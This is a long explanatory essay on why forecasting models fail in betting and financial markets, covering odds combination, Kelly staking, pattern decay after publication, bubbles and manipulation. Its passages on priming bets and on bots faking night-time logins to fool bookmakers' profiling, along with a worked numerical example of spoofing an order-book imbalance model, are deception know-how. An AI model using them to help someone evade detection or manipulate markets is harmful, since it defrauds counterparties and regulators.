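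In a 1994 paper, Benter explained why such a model's apparent edges are too large. A bettor backs a horse when the model rates it well above the public's estimate. Sometimes the public is wrong, but sometimes it has information that the model lacks, such as that the horse looked lame in the paddock. These horses therefore win less often than the model predicts, even if its predictions are right on average over all horses. This is a form of the winner's curse, because the bettor's own rule tends to select horses that the model overrates.

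Benter's remedy was to treat the public odds as a second forecast and combine the two. If $f_i$ is the model's probability for horse $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the public's, the combined probability is

$$c_i = \frac{\exp(\alpha \ln f_i + \beta \ln \pi_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha \ln f_j + \beta \ln \pi_j)}.$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the values that best explain the winners of past races. The bettor should estimate them from races that were not used to build the model, or the model will get too much weight. If $\alpha$ is zero, the model adds nothing to the public odds.

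In a hypothetical two-horse race, the model's and the public's estimates each have a weight of 0.5, and the operator keeps 17% of the pool. The public has put 40% of the money on one horse, so a winning $1 bet returns 0.83/0.40, or about $2.08. If the model gives this horse a 60% chance, the bet appears to offer an edge of 24.5%, but the combined probability is 50%, which reduces the edge to about 4%. If the model gives it a 50% chance, the apparent edge is about 4%, but the combined probability is 45% and the bettor should expect to lose about 7% of the stake.

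Benter judged a model by how much adding it to the public odds improved their accuracy. By this measure, a fairly inaccurate model that uses facts the public neglects can score higher than a more accurate one that mostly duplicates the information in the public odds.

He reported significant profits over five years of actual betting. People who lose money with a racing model seldom publish their results, so his success doesn't show that the method usually works. His operation later became very large, and the Business Standard's *The gambler who cracked the horse-racing code* describes a night when his algorithm made 51,381 bets on one race.

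The public odds can be distorted too, possibly on purpose. American tracks publish forecasts called morning-line odds before betting opens. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) sets out a model in which casual bettors at the track trust these forecasts, which make long shots look better than they are. In the model, bettors elsewhere check the forecasts against past results and back the underpriced favourites. The track has no stake in the result but takes a share of every bet, so it can gain by misleading the casual bettors if this brings in more money from the others.

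### Prices that exploit bettors' biases

Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, found that bookmakers take large positions on the outcomes of games, rather than attracting equal money on both sides and living off commission, as people often assume. They predict games better than their customers do, and set prices that exploit the customers' biases. His data were about 20,000 bets by 285 people in a season-long contest on American football. These people may have bet somewhat differently than they would have outside the contest.

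American bookmakers usually offer bets on whether the favourite will win by more than a set number of points, called the spread (different from a market maker's spread). The customer risks $110 to win $100, and the extra $10 is the bookmaker's commission. Because of this commission, a bookmaker that sets the spread so that each side has a 50% chance makes an average of $5 per bet, however its customers divide between the two sides.

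Suppose most customers like to back favourites. The bookmaker raises the point spread until the favourite has only a 48% chance of covering it, and 65% of customers still choose the favourite. The bookmaker makes an average of $9.20 on each of their bets and 80 cents on each bet on the underdog. Its average profit is $6.26 per bet, 25% more than before. It takes more risk on each game, but this largely averages out over many games.

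A customer who spots the bias still can't profit from it, because the underdog wins only 52% of the time and someone risking $110 to win $100 has to win 52.4% of the time to break even. The commission thus gives the bookmaker room to misprice games safely. An earlier version of the work, *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2003), found little evidence that any bettors could systematically win even at these distorted prices.

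A bookmaker's price may therefore differ from its forecast, and a bettor who treats the price as the forecast is learning partly from a number chosen to exploit other bettors. Some bookmakers also set different prices for different customers. Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* found that the larger illegal operations did this based on each customer's betting patterns.

### Beating bookmakers with their own odds

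Bookmakers' odds are slightly biased, but the average across many bookmakers is still a very good forecast. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) used this average to find individual bookmakers whose odds differed from it, without needing to know anything about football.

They worked with decimal odds, which give the total return on a one-dollar bet that wins. For each possible result of a game, they averaged the odds from up to 32 bookmakers and took the inverse, which they called the consensus probability $p_{\text{cons}}$. In 479,440 football games between 2005 and 2015, home teams won about 3.4 percentage points less often than this figure, because the odds include the bookmakers' commission. The gap hardly varied with the size of the probability. Their rule was to bet when

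$$\text{highest odds on offer} > \frac{1}{p_{\text{cons}} - 0.05}.$$

If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the consensus probability is 50% and the true chance is about 46.6%. The rule is to bet only if some bookmaker offers more than 2.22, which gives an edge of at least 3.6%. A bookmaker might offer such odds to attract customers, or to balance its book after taking too many bets on the other team.

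| Test | Bets | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation at closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation at odds 1 to 5 hours before the game, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Paper trading, March to April 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real bets, April to September 2016 | 265 | 7.2% |

Random bets at the highest odds lost 3.3% in the first simulation and about broke even in the second, so the rule did much better than luck would explain. Kaunitz and colleagues report an 8.5% return on their real bets, but their profit of $957.50 on 265 bets of $50 is a return of 7.2%.

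The simulations probably overstate what a bettor could earn. Kaunitz and colleagues chose the margin of 0.05 by comparing simulated results at different values, so the ten-year simulation partly tests the strategy on the data used to tune it. The second simulation doesn't have this problem, but it assumes that all the listed odds were available. When the researchers began checking bookmakers' websites by hand, about 30% of the listed odds had already changed. The simulation still made money when they reran it with a random 30% of games removed, but odds don't disappear at random, because a bookmaker has most reason to correct its worst mistakes.

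The real bets alone are weak evidence. At odds of about 2.3, the result of a single bet has a standard deviation of about 115% of the stake. Over 265 bets, the average return has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, as large as the return. Even with the paper bets included, random betting would have done as well about one time in 11.

The experiment ended when bookmakers began to restrict the accounts, within a few months of the first real bet. Some bets had to wait for manual approval, and one bookmaker cut the maximum stake to $1.25. Kaunitz and colleagues noted that these restrictions would also have biased their results, because the bookmakers probably didn't choose at random which bets to limit. The study is good evidence that some bookmakers offer overly generous odds, but much weaker evidence that a customer can keep profiting from them. Published odds can therefore be misleading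 data for a bettor with a model, because the bookmaker may not accept a useful stake at those odds from someone likely to win.

### How bookmakers identify skilled customers

Bookmakers can restrict a customer long before the customer's profits can be distinguished from luck. With an edge of 5% and results as variable as those above, a bettor needs about 2,100 bets before the expected profit is two standard errors above zero. Bookmakers therefore look at the odds the customer takes and compare them with the closing line, which is the final odds before a game starts, after bettors have had time to correct earlier mistakes. A customer who often gets better odds than the closing line is probably skilled, whatever the results of the bets.

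This measure is far less noisy than profit. Suppose a customer's odds beat the closing odds by 5% on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points from one bet to the next. The average is then two standard errors above zero after 16 bets. The test assumes that the closing line is accurate, and it works less well in markets where few people bet.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) includes a memo on how the state's bookmakers use such information. Each customer has a stake factor, a number that raises or lowers their maximum bet relative to the default. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have a reduced limit, and those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, whom bookmakers reward with perks and personal attention.

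Bookmakers also collect information unrelated to odds, including the customer's device and payment method, how often they check the app and when they tend to bet, according to *Inside the Algorithms Sportsbooks Use to Track Bettors* (Pompliano, 2026). The New York Times reported in 2026 that DraftKings, a large American bookmaker, had used machine learning to aim promotions at losing customers. The company's president of operations denied that it used AI to target losing gamblers, according to ProPublica's *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*.

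The profiling can catch people who have won very little. Mint's *Sports betting companies weed out winners. Gamblers want to know why* describes a man whose bookmaker limited him to bets of $5 or $10 after he had made a total of $200 there. So small a profit wouldn't explain the limit, but the odds he was taking might.

### How skilled bettors disguise themselves

Some professionals get other people to place their bets. The sports bettor Billy Walters sent teams around Las Vegas to bet for him, and Vice's *A safe bet* describes professionals who bet through networks of accounts in other names. Others use their own accounts but place bad bets at first to mislead the bookmaker, which bettors call priming. How Gambling Works' *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts* recounts how its writer learned of priming from a friend after three bookmakers had limited his accounts in a week. The friend's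 example was a $100 bet that three baseball stars would all hit home runs.

BNN Bloomberg's *Sports betting apps are even more toxic than you thought* (2024) gives more examples of bettors disguising themselves. The professional Rufus Peabody might open an account in New York and bet on the Yankees just before each game for a few weeks, as a local fan would. One bettor set up a bot to log in between 2 and 4 a.m. every day to make it look as if he couldn't sleep without checking his bets. Another requests withdrawals and then cancels them.

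Priming can be profitable even when the early bets lose money. Suppose a bettor stakes $5,000 on bets that lose 10% on average, at an expected cost of $500, and the bookmaker raises the limit from $50 to $1,000. With an edge of 3%, the bettor then expects to make $30 per bet instead of $1.50, and the extra $28.50 recovers the cost after 18 bets. The signals that cost least to fake are the least reliable for the bookmaker. A bettor can have a bot log in at night for free, but looking bad against the closing line usually costs money because it requires taking bad prices.

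A ProPublica reporter's experiment suggests that bookmakers reward the behaviour professionals imitate. In *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account*, he describes deliberately betting like a problem gambler. DraftKings made him a VIP after three weeks and about $6,000 of losses. This was only one account, and the losses were real, so the experiment doesn't show whether easily faked signals such as night-time logins would have worked without them. If they do work, professionals who use them make real addicts harder to recognise for any bookmaker that wants to protect them.

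### What regulators found about betting limits

The British regulator collected data on almost 15 million accounts that had placed at least one bet in 2024. Rhodes (2025), in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators*, reported that bookmakers had restricted 4.31% of them for commercial reasons. The most common method was to cut the maximum stake, which left most of the affected customers with less than a tenth of the normal maximum. Bookmakers had closed about half of the restricted accounts.

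About 47% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers restricted roughly 8% of accounts in profit and 3% of losing accounts. Bookmakers did not restrict most winners, probably because most had been lucky. Some restricted customers who had lost money may still have been beating the closing line, and others may have misused promotions.

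The rate was lower in Massachusetts, where bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts in December 2024, about 70% of them to less than a quarter of the default stake. The British figure includes closures and leaves out dormant accounts, which explains part of the difference. Surveys of keen bettors give much higher numbers. In Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, 31.9% of almost 10,000 respondents said that a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year. Such people bet more, hold accounts with several bookmakers, and may be more likely to answer a survey if they have a grievance.

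The Massachusetts Gaming Commission also compared customers' limits six months apart. Most limits had not changed, even when the customer's record against the closing line had changed substantially. A bettor whom a bookmaker has marked as skilled will therefore probably stay limited. A bettor who gets a high limit by priming may also keep it for some time after starting to bet well, which makes priming more valuable.

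Bookmakers say they are protecting themselves against abuse rather than punishing success. DraftKings told CBS News (*Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners*) that it limits fewer than 0.15% of accounts, generally because the customer seeks out errors and discrepancies in odds, whether or not they are winning. This is consistent with the Massachusetts findings, since looking for discrepancies is one way to beat the closing line. Kaunitz and colleagues also looked for discrepancies in odds.

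*Do online sportsbooks limit or ban winners* quotes a May 2025 report by the Wyoming regulator, which found that bookmakers imposed most limits on customers in response to some form of cheating, such as opening several accounts to collect promotions or betting from inside a stadium before the television pictures reached the bookmaker. Of the reasons for limits, the only one that concerned the regulator was that some bookmakers limited customers for finding mistakes in the odds.

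Massachusetts requires bookmakers to explain why they limit customers' bets but does not restrict the limits themselves. At a hearing in September 2025, a consultant compared limited bettors with card counters and said that casinos usually tell counters why they are limiting them, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). In February 2026 the commission voted unanimously to make bookmakers notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them, as Edelstein (2026) reported in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why*, and the rule took effect on June 1. CBS Sports' *Massachusetts becomes first state to require sportsbooks to explain why they limit* found that many of the first notices cited "perceived market inefficiency", while some from DraftKings mentioned exploiting delays in live odds. The notices are fairer to customers, but they also show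 skilled bettors which habits to hide.

### How much to stake on an uncertain edge

A bettor who has an edge and can get bets accepted still has to decide how much to stake. The standard rule, published in 1956 by John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, is to stake the fraction of one's money that maximizes its long-run growth rate. Thorp used this rule in blackjack.

For an even-money bet that wins with probability $p$, a bettor who stakes a fraction $f$ multiplies their money by $1 + f$ after a win and by $1 - f$ after a loss. The expected growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

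$$G(f) = p\ln(1 + f) + (1 - p)\ln(1 - f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/(1 + f) = (1 - p)/(1 - f)$, so the best fraction is $f^* = 2p - 1$. A bettor with a 51% chance should stake 2%. For small stakes, $G(f)$ is close to $(2p - 1)f - f^2/2$. The first term is the edge multiplied by the stake, and the second is the growth lost to volatility, which rises with the square of the stake. Doubling the stake from the best level doubles the first term and quadruples the second, which makes them equal.

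Suppose the true probability is 51% and the bettor starts with $1,000.

| Estimated probability | Stake | Expected growth per bet | Typical (median) result after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 1% | 0.015% | $1,162 |
| 51% | 2% | 0.020% | $1,221 |
| 52% | 4% | About zero | $1,000 |
| 53% | 6% | −0.060% | $548 |

An error of one percentage point thus removes all the growth, and with an error of two the bettor typically loses almost half their money, although every bet has a positive edge. The average result at a 4% stake is still about $2,200, but a few very lucky bettors account for the gain. The mistake is also hard to notice, because even after 10,000 bets the share of wins has a standard error of half a percentage point.

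Underestimating the chance of winning is safer than overestimating it, because a bettor who puts the chance at 50% or less doesn't bet and loses nothing, while the damage from overestimating has no such limit. The selection effect that Benter described also makes overestimates more common among the bets people place.

In the two-horse example, a bettor who trusted the model's 60% estimate would stake 23% of their money. If the true chance is 50%, the best stake is about 3.5%, and a bettor who keeps staking 23% on such races typically loses half their money in about 35 races.

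Many professionals stake only a half or a third of what Kelly's formula recommends. If the estimate is right, half the stake gives about three quarters of the maximum growth with half the volatility. It is also the stake the formula recommends for a probability halfway between the bettor's estimate and the break-even point. A bettor who estimates 52% at even money and stakes 2% instead of the recommended 4% is betting as if the chance were 51%. But staking a fixed fraction isn't enough when the estimate is far off. In the two-horse race, half the recommended stake is still more than 11%, and the bettor would still lose money over time. The bettor has to correct the probability first, as Benter did with the public odds, and then reduce the stake to allow for the remaining error.

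## Patterns that disappear when people trade on them

A model can fail even when all its data are true and nobody is trying to fool anyone, as a bettor does by losing on purpose to mislead a bookmaker. Suppose two funds discover that a certain share usually rises in the week after good sales figures. They compete to buy it as soon as the figures come out, so the price rises sooner and less of the rise is left for either of them. Neither fund gains from the other's errors or needs to know that the other exists. A model trained on the earlier prices will still predict a profit that is no longer there.

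### A coin that everyone has watched

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, argued that a pattern in prices weakens because people notice it and act on it. His example is a coin with an unknown bias that has landed heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method, estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which gives 10/11. Yudkowsky wrote that this is a good answer in science, but that in finance the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty if everyone else saw the same flips.

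A commenter objected that the market's beliefs don't affect the coin. A contract that pays one dollar on heads should cost 10/11 of a dollar, and its buyer should expect to break even. Yudkowsky then added a note calling the example a humorous exaggeration in which heads stood for an above-market return.

Suppose that, before the tenth flip, a trader buys a contract that pays a dollar if the eleventh flip is heads. It costs 10/11 of a dollar, or 90.9 cents, because the estimated probability of heads is 10/11. If the tenth flip is heads, the estimate rises to 11/12 and the trader gains 0.76 cents. If it is tails, the estimate falls to 10/12 and the trader loses 7.58 cents. The gain is ten times as likely as the loss but a tenth of the size, so the expected change is zero. The trader can predict that the coin will probably land heads and that the price will probably rise, but can't expect to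 make money from either prediction.

The claim also applies only to patterns that somebody can profit from. Another commenter pointed out that two shares in the same company have almost the same price, and that this won't change just because people know about it.

### Samuelson's argument

The economist Paul Samuelson gave a general version of this reasoning in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. Let $X$ be the amount a contract will eventually pay, and let $I_t$ be everything traders know at time $t$, including all past prices. If traders care only about expected money and interest is negligible, the argument has four steps:

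1. Today's price is the expected payoff given what traders know, $P_t = \mathbb{E}[X \mid I_t]$. If it were lower, traders would expect to profit by buying, and this would push it up.
2. Tomorrow's price will be $P_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}[X \mid I_{t+1}]$ for the same reason.
3. Traders can't expect to revise their estimate in a particular direction. If they expected to raise it tomorrow, they should raise it now.
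4. The expected price tomorrow is therefore the price today:

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1} \mid I_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[X \mid I_{t+1}] \,\big|\, I_t\big] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid I_t] = P_t.$$

A price with this property is a martingale. Its next change is uncorrelated with all earlier ones, so a model trained on past prices can't predict it on average. The payoff may still be easy to predict. For example, if wheat always gets cheaper after the harvest, a contract for delivery after the harvest is already cheap in spring.

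Investors usually want a return for tying up their money, and Samuelson extended the result to prices that grow at a constant average rate. Sims (1980) noted in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* that competitive prices need not be martingales, though they should approximate them over short intervals. The first step also assumes, without showing how, that traders have already competed away any difference between the price and the expected payoff.

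### A share that rises every Friday

Suppose a share closes at $100 from Monday to Thursday and at $102 on Friday every week. Buying and selling it costs 20 cents in total. The first trader to notice buys at Thursday's close and sells at Friday's, for a profit of $1.80. Repeating this every week and reinvesting the profits would multiply the trader's money by about 2.5 in a year.

Other traders notice too, and their buying pushes Thursday's price up to $101.80, where the trade only just covers its costs. The share now jumps on Thursday, so traders start buying on Wednesday. This moves the jump to Wednesday, so traders buy on Tuesday and then on Monday.

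| Closing price | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone notices | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $102 |
| After traders buy on Thursday | $100 | $100 | $100 | $101.80 | $102 |
| After traders buy on Wednesday | $100 | $100 | $101.80 | $101.80 | $102 |
| After traders buy on Tuesday and Monday | $101.80 | $101.80 | $101.80 | $101.80 | $102 |

The table keeps Friday's price fixed for simplicity. In practice, the traders' sales would lower it, and the price would settle somewhere between $100 and $102 for the whole week. If the original rise came from a fund that bought every Friday, the traders would be buying ahead of its predictable purchases, at the fund's expense.

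A weekly rise of up to 20 cents a share can remain, because trading costs at least 20 cents a share and nobody can profit from removing it. A model trained on the old prices still predicts a rise of $2. If the actual rise is 20 cents and the model's owner pays 30 cents a share to trade, following the model loses 10 cents a share every week.

In *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, Malkiel (2003) described the January effect, in which shares, especially those of small companies, tend to do unusually well at the start of the year. He argued that investors would buy on the last day of December, then a day earlier, and so on until the pattern disappeared. He wrote that the effect became unreliable after it received publicity.

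Other researchers disagree. *The January Effect Still There after All These Years* reported that the effect had not significantly weakened 17 years after its discovery, although investors could exploit it cheaply. *The January Effect* also found it remarkably consistent over time in small companies' shares. Malkiel thought that trading costs were too high for anyone to profit from it. If so, traders had little reason to compete it away, which would explain why it lasted. The Friday example therefore shows what traders have an incentive to do, but in real markets a pattern may take decades to disappear.

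### Why some predictability has to remain

If traders competed until no profit was left, nobody would earn anything by finding patterns. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all information that is costly to gather. If they did, any trader could stop paying for information and read it from the price for free. But if everyone stopped, the price would no longer contain the information, and somebody would gain by paying for it again.

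In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, an asset's payoff is the sum of two random parts. Traders can pay to learn the first part, but nobody can learn the second. Those who don't pay can only estimate the first part from the price, because random changes in the asset's supply also affect the price. As more traders pay, the others can infer more from the price, and the advantage of paying shrinks. In equilibrium, that advantage just offsets the cost.

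Let $\rho^2$ be the squared correlation between the price and the information, which is 1 if the price reveals everything. Let $n$ be the variance of the part traders can learn divided by the variance of the part they can't, and let $a$ measure how much they dislike risk. As long as some traders pay and others don't,

$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}.$$

Suppose $ac = 0.05$ and the two parts vary equally, so that $n = 1$. The price then fails to reveal about 10.5% of the variation in the information. Halving the cost reduces this to 5.1%. Grossman and Stiglitz called this incomplete revelation an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

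The amount of random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula. More variation makes the price harder to read, but this leads more traders to pay for information, and the two effects cancel exactly. Without random variation, the price reveals all the purchased information as soon as anyone pays for it, and the model has no equilibrium. The exact formula depends on assumptions about the traders' preferences and the distributions, but the argument that somebody has to be paid for gathering information is more general.

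It also suggests which patterns might last. Anyone can find a Friday rise in a free list of past prices, so trading should shrink the rise to little more than the cost of trading on it. If a pattern takes $1 million a year of research to find, firms will stop looking for it once each can expect to earn only about that much. A firm whose model predicts a profit far larger than the research cost should be able to explain why others haven't copied it.

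### Patterns that were never real

Some patterns stop working because they were only luck. When researchers test thousands of patterns on the same past prices, a few will look profitable by chance. Searching the data until something fits is called data mining. Choosing a trading rule this way leads to backtest overfitting, where the rule fits accidents in the data it was tested on.

Harvey (2017), in *The Scientific Outlook in Financial Economics*, gave a deliberately silly example. He had a research assistant group American shares by the first, second or third letter of their ticker symbols (the abbreviations exchanges use for them), then look for the best strategy of buying one group and selling another short (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). There were 25,280 combinations, from 3,160 pairs of groups and two options each for the period, the weighting and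 how often to update the portfolio.

The best strategy had a t-statistic, its average return divided by the standard error, of 3.23. Researchers commonly count anything above 2 as significant. But if none of the 25,280 strategies had any real return, about 31 would still have a t-statistic of at least 3.23 or at most -3.23 by luck.

Harvey and two colleagues had earlier recommended a threshold of 3, but he warned that even this isn't enough if real patterns are rare. If one in every 1,000 tested patterns is real and the test always detects it, about 2.7 of the other 999 will also pass by luck. Almost three quarters of the patterns that pass will then be false. Readers may not know how many patterns failed, because journals prefer positive results and researchers often don't submit negative ones.

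A pattern that was only luck looks good in the original data but stops earning money as soon as those data end, even if nobody has heard of it. Traders can also compete away the profits from a real pattern, but only after they learn about it, so the timing of the two declines should differ.

### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used this difference in timing to separate the two explanations. They collected 97 characteristics of companies and shares that 80 published studies had reported as predictors of which shares would do better than others. For most characteristics, they measured the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the worst. Their data ended in 2013.

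| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| After those data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated declines come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from declines calculated from the averages.

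The predictors' average return fell by about a quarter after the original data ended, then fell again after publication. If all the predictors had been luck, the first fall would have taken the return to zero. Luck in about a quarter of the returns could explain the first fall, but the return would not have fallen again if traders had ignored the studies. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 percentage points of the decline to data mining and at least 32 to trading by people who had learned of the research. The 26 points are an upper limit because some traders probably read the studies before publication.

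The second drop could also reflect a general trend, since trading became cheaper over these decades and hedge funds grew. But when McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the others in the same month, which removes any trend common to all of them, returns still fell by 53% after publication. Short selling in the shares that a predictor rated worst, compared with those it rated best, also roughly tripled after publication. Returns after publication were lower for predictors based on shares that could be traded cheaply and easily, as expected if competition were the cause.

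They also found that returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns. This fits both explanations, since those predictors may have attracted the most traders, or their original returns may have owed the most to luck.

Later studies mostly confirm the decline but differ on its cause. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) found that returns were about 25% lower three years after the original data ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. If the decline were due to luck in the original data, it should have appeared within months, so the gradual drop suggests that traders were slowly learning about the patterns.

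*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) found that returns from published patterns fell by an average of 42% after the original studies' data ended. Patterns that a computer found by searching past data, with no theory behind them, also kept about half their returns, so it is less clear that traders learned about the published patterns from journals. Traders may have found them in the same data, or luck may explain more of the original returns than McLean and Pontiff's estimate allows.

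*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) studied 72 patterns and found that the best predictor of a pattern's decline was its publication date, with more recently published patterns declining more. This might mean that traders now react faster, or that researchers have used up the simple patterns and are searching through more complicated ones, which makes them more likely to find patterns that arose by chance.

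Investors who trade mainly in large companies may earn little from published patterns. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) found that the median pattern earned about 0.48% a month across all shares up to 2005. After 2005, it earned only 0.07% a month in the largest companies, which make up 90% of the market's value. The two figures cover different periods and different companies, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of publication alone. But it shows how much investors could overestimate future profits by relying on the original studies.

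### Momentum

Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing better than others. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman published a well-known study of it in 1993. According to McLean and Pontiff, Jegadeesh and Titman found in a 2001 follow-up that momentum returns had increased since publication, even though traders could have used the published findings to compete them away.

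Trading on momentum can weaken or strengthen it, depending on the cause, and Malkiel describes two possible causes. If investors react too slowly to news, momentum traders help the price reach the right level sooner, which weakens the pattern. If investors are buying shares because they have been rising, momentum traders add to the rise and can make the pattern stronger, at least until they try to sell.

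Momentum might also last because it is expensive or risky to exploit. The list of recent winners changes often, so a momentum investor has to trade a lot, and Malkiel cites studies in which trading costs used up the profits. He also notes that momentum strategies seemed to do well at times in the late 1990s but had highly negative returns in 2000. A pattern can persist after it becomes widely known if exploiting it costs more than it earns, as with the last 20 cents of the Friday rise.

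There is only poor evidence that a return will last because it compensates investors for risk. Some economists expect it to, since publicity doesn't make the risk more attractive, but *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* reports that patterns researchers had explained by risk also declined, by 79% after publication in one version of the test. Momentum may be an exception, but its long survival doesn't show that other well-known patterns will last.

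### Bubbles

In a bubble, people buy something for more than it seems to be worth because they expect to sell it for even more. Their expectation helps to raise the price, which seems to contradict the claim that patterns weaken when people act on them.

A long rise can be consistent with Samuelson's argument. Suppose a share worth $40 sells for $100, and each month there is a 5% chance that its price will collapse to $40. Buyers break even on average if the price rises to $103.16 in a month without a collapse, because a 95% chance of gaining $3.16 offsets a 5% chance of losing $60. As with the contract on the coin, the price usually goes up but the expected change is zero. If the same rule applies every month, there is a 29% chance of two years without a collapse, and the data from those two years would train a model only on rises.

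Even a trader who knows the share is worth $40 may be unable to profit. After two years without a collapse, the price would be about $245, and someone who had sold short at $100 would be down $145 a share. Real investors are also much less sure what a share is worth. Malkiel points out that many professionals considered internet shares fairly priced in the late 1990s, and argues that the size of the bubble was clear only in hindsight.

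Rising prices can attract buyers for years, but people who trade on the belief that prices will always rise eventually make it false. The bubble ends at the latest when too few people are able and willing to keep buying. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described how traders who know this try to sell just before everyone else does, which helps cause the crash.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about the mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. If past defaults were unrelated, a large pool of mortgages looks safe. Investors rush to buy such pools, which lowers mortgage rates and, in his account, makes defaults more common and more likely to happen together. Another commenter replied that cheaper mortgages needn't have this effect, and that the models had been wrong from the start. Either way, a model trained on the earlier defaults would have underestimated the risk.

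## False signals and tampered outcomes

Deception means changing what a forecaster observes in order to profit from the resulting error. It differs from competing away a pattern, which makes a model lose money even though it learned from true data. To deceive forecasters, a shareholder might spread a false takeover rumour, a trader might buy shares so that others read the rising price as good news, and a gambler might interfere with the event that people are betting on. The professional bettors who place bad bets to keep their limits high are also deceivers, since they change the record that the bookmaker studies.

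Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, distinguished releasing false information from a less obvious method, in which an uninformed trader simply buys and sells shares. The working-paper version, *Stock Price Manipulation*, notes that a 1934 American law banned false information about companies and barred managers from selling their own firm's shares short. The ban on short selling removed one reason for managers to harm their firm. In 1901, the managers of American Steel and Wire sold its shares short, closed its mills, bought the shares back after the price fell, and reopened the mills.

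### When deception pays

Deception pays if the expected gain from others' mistaken response exceeds the cost of the signal. Suppose others respond with probability $q$, and their response moves the price by $d$ in favour of a deceiver with $Q$ units to trade. If the signal costs $c$, including any expected fine, the condition is $qQd > c$.

Starting a rumour costs little, but pushing up a price by buying costs more because the manipulator normally has to sell again. In the Glosten–Milgrom example with 20% informed traders, an uninformed trader can buy the asset at 0.60 but then sell it back to the market maker for only 0.50. The trader loses ten cents because the market maker treats the purchase as good news about the asset and the sale as bad news.

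Allen and Gale showed that such a trader can still profit if investors think the trader might be informed. It helps if purchases carry more information than sales. Suppose traders with bad news can't sell, perhaps because they own no shares and can't borrow any. Every sale then comes from someone trading for reasons other than bad news, so the market maker has no reason to lower its price after a sale. A manipulator can buy one share at $0.60 and a second at $0.69, then sell both at $0.69 and gain nine cents. A market maker that expected this would raise its price less after each purchase.

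A manipulator can also lose money on the purchases that create the false signal and recover it from a separate bet on the price.

### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply and demand. It works on models that predict the next price move from the order book, the list of offers waiting to trade. A common input is the imbalance between the quantity $B$ that people are bidding for and the quantity $A$ that they are offering:

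$$I = \frac{B - A}{B + A}.$$

Suppose the best buying price is $100.00 and the best selling price is $100.01, with 500 units on each side, so the imbalance is 0. A spoofer who wants to sell 300 units offers them at $100.02, just outside the orders the model counts, and adds false bids for 2,000 units slightly below $100.00. The imbalance rises to 2,000/3,000, or 0.67. A model that buys whenever the imbalance exceeds 0.5 takes the 500 units at $100.01 and then the spoofer's 300 at $100.02. The spoofer then cancels the false bids, having received $6 more than from selling at $100.00.

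The spoofer's main risk is that somebody sells to the false bids. If the spoofer would lose three cents on each of the 2,000 units, or $60, when this happens, spoofing is profitable on average as long as it happens less than about one time in 11. Keeping the false bids slightly below the best price makes such a sale less likely, because the honest bids fill first.

The model's rule may be sensible on genuine data. Suppose a real imbalance of this size precedes an average rise of one cent, and a false one precedes a fall of two cents. The rule then makes money as long as fewer than a third of the large imbalances are false. Above that share, a model that tracks its losses should stop responding to them, so a spoofer has reason not to fake them too often.

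American law has explicitly banned spoofing in futures markets since 2010 and defines it as placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. That intention is hard to prove because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders when prices move. Investigators therefore look for a repeated pattern, such as large orders on one side that are cancelled as soon as a small order on the other side fills.

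The best-known case is that of Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in west London. His program placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that other traders could see them but seldom buy from them. Sarao used it on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. The American futures regulator alleged that the orders were worth almost $200 million that day and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing and agreed to give up about $12.9 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

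Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but not that his spoofing caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many days when the market did not crash, and the regulators' 2010 report emphasised a mutual fund company's automated sale of 75,000 contracts. His false orders may still have made the market more fragile that afternoon.

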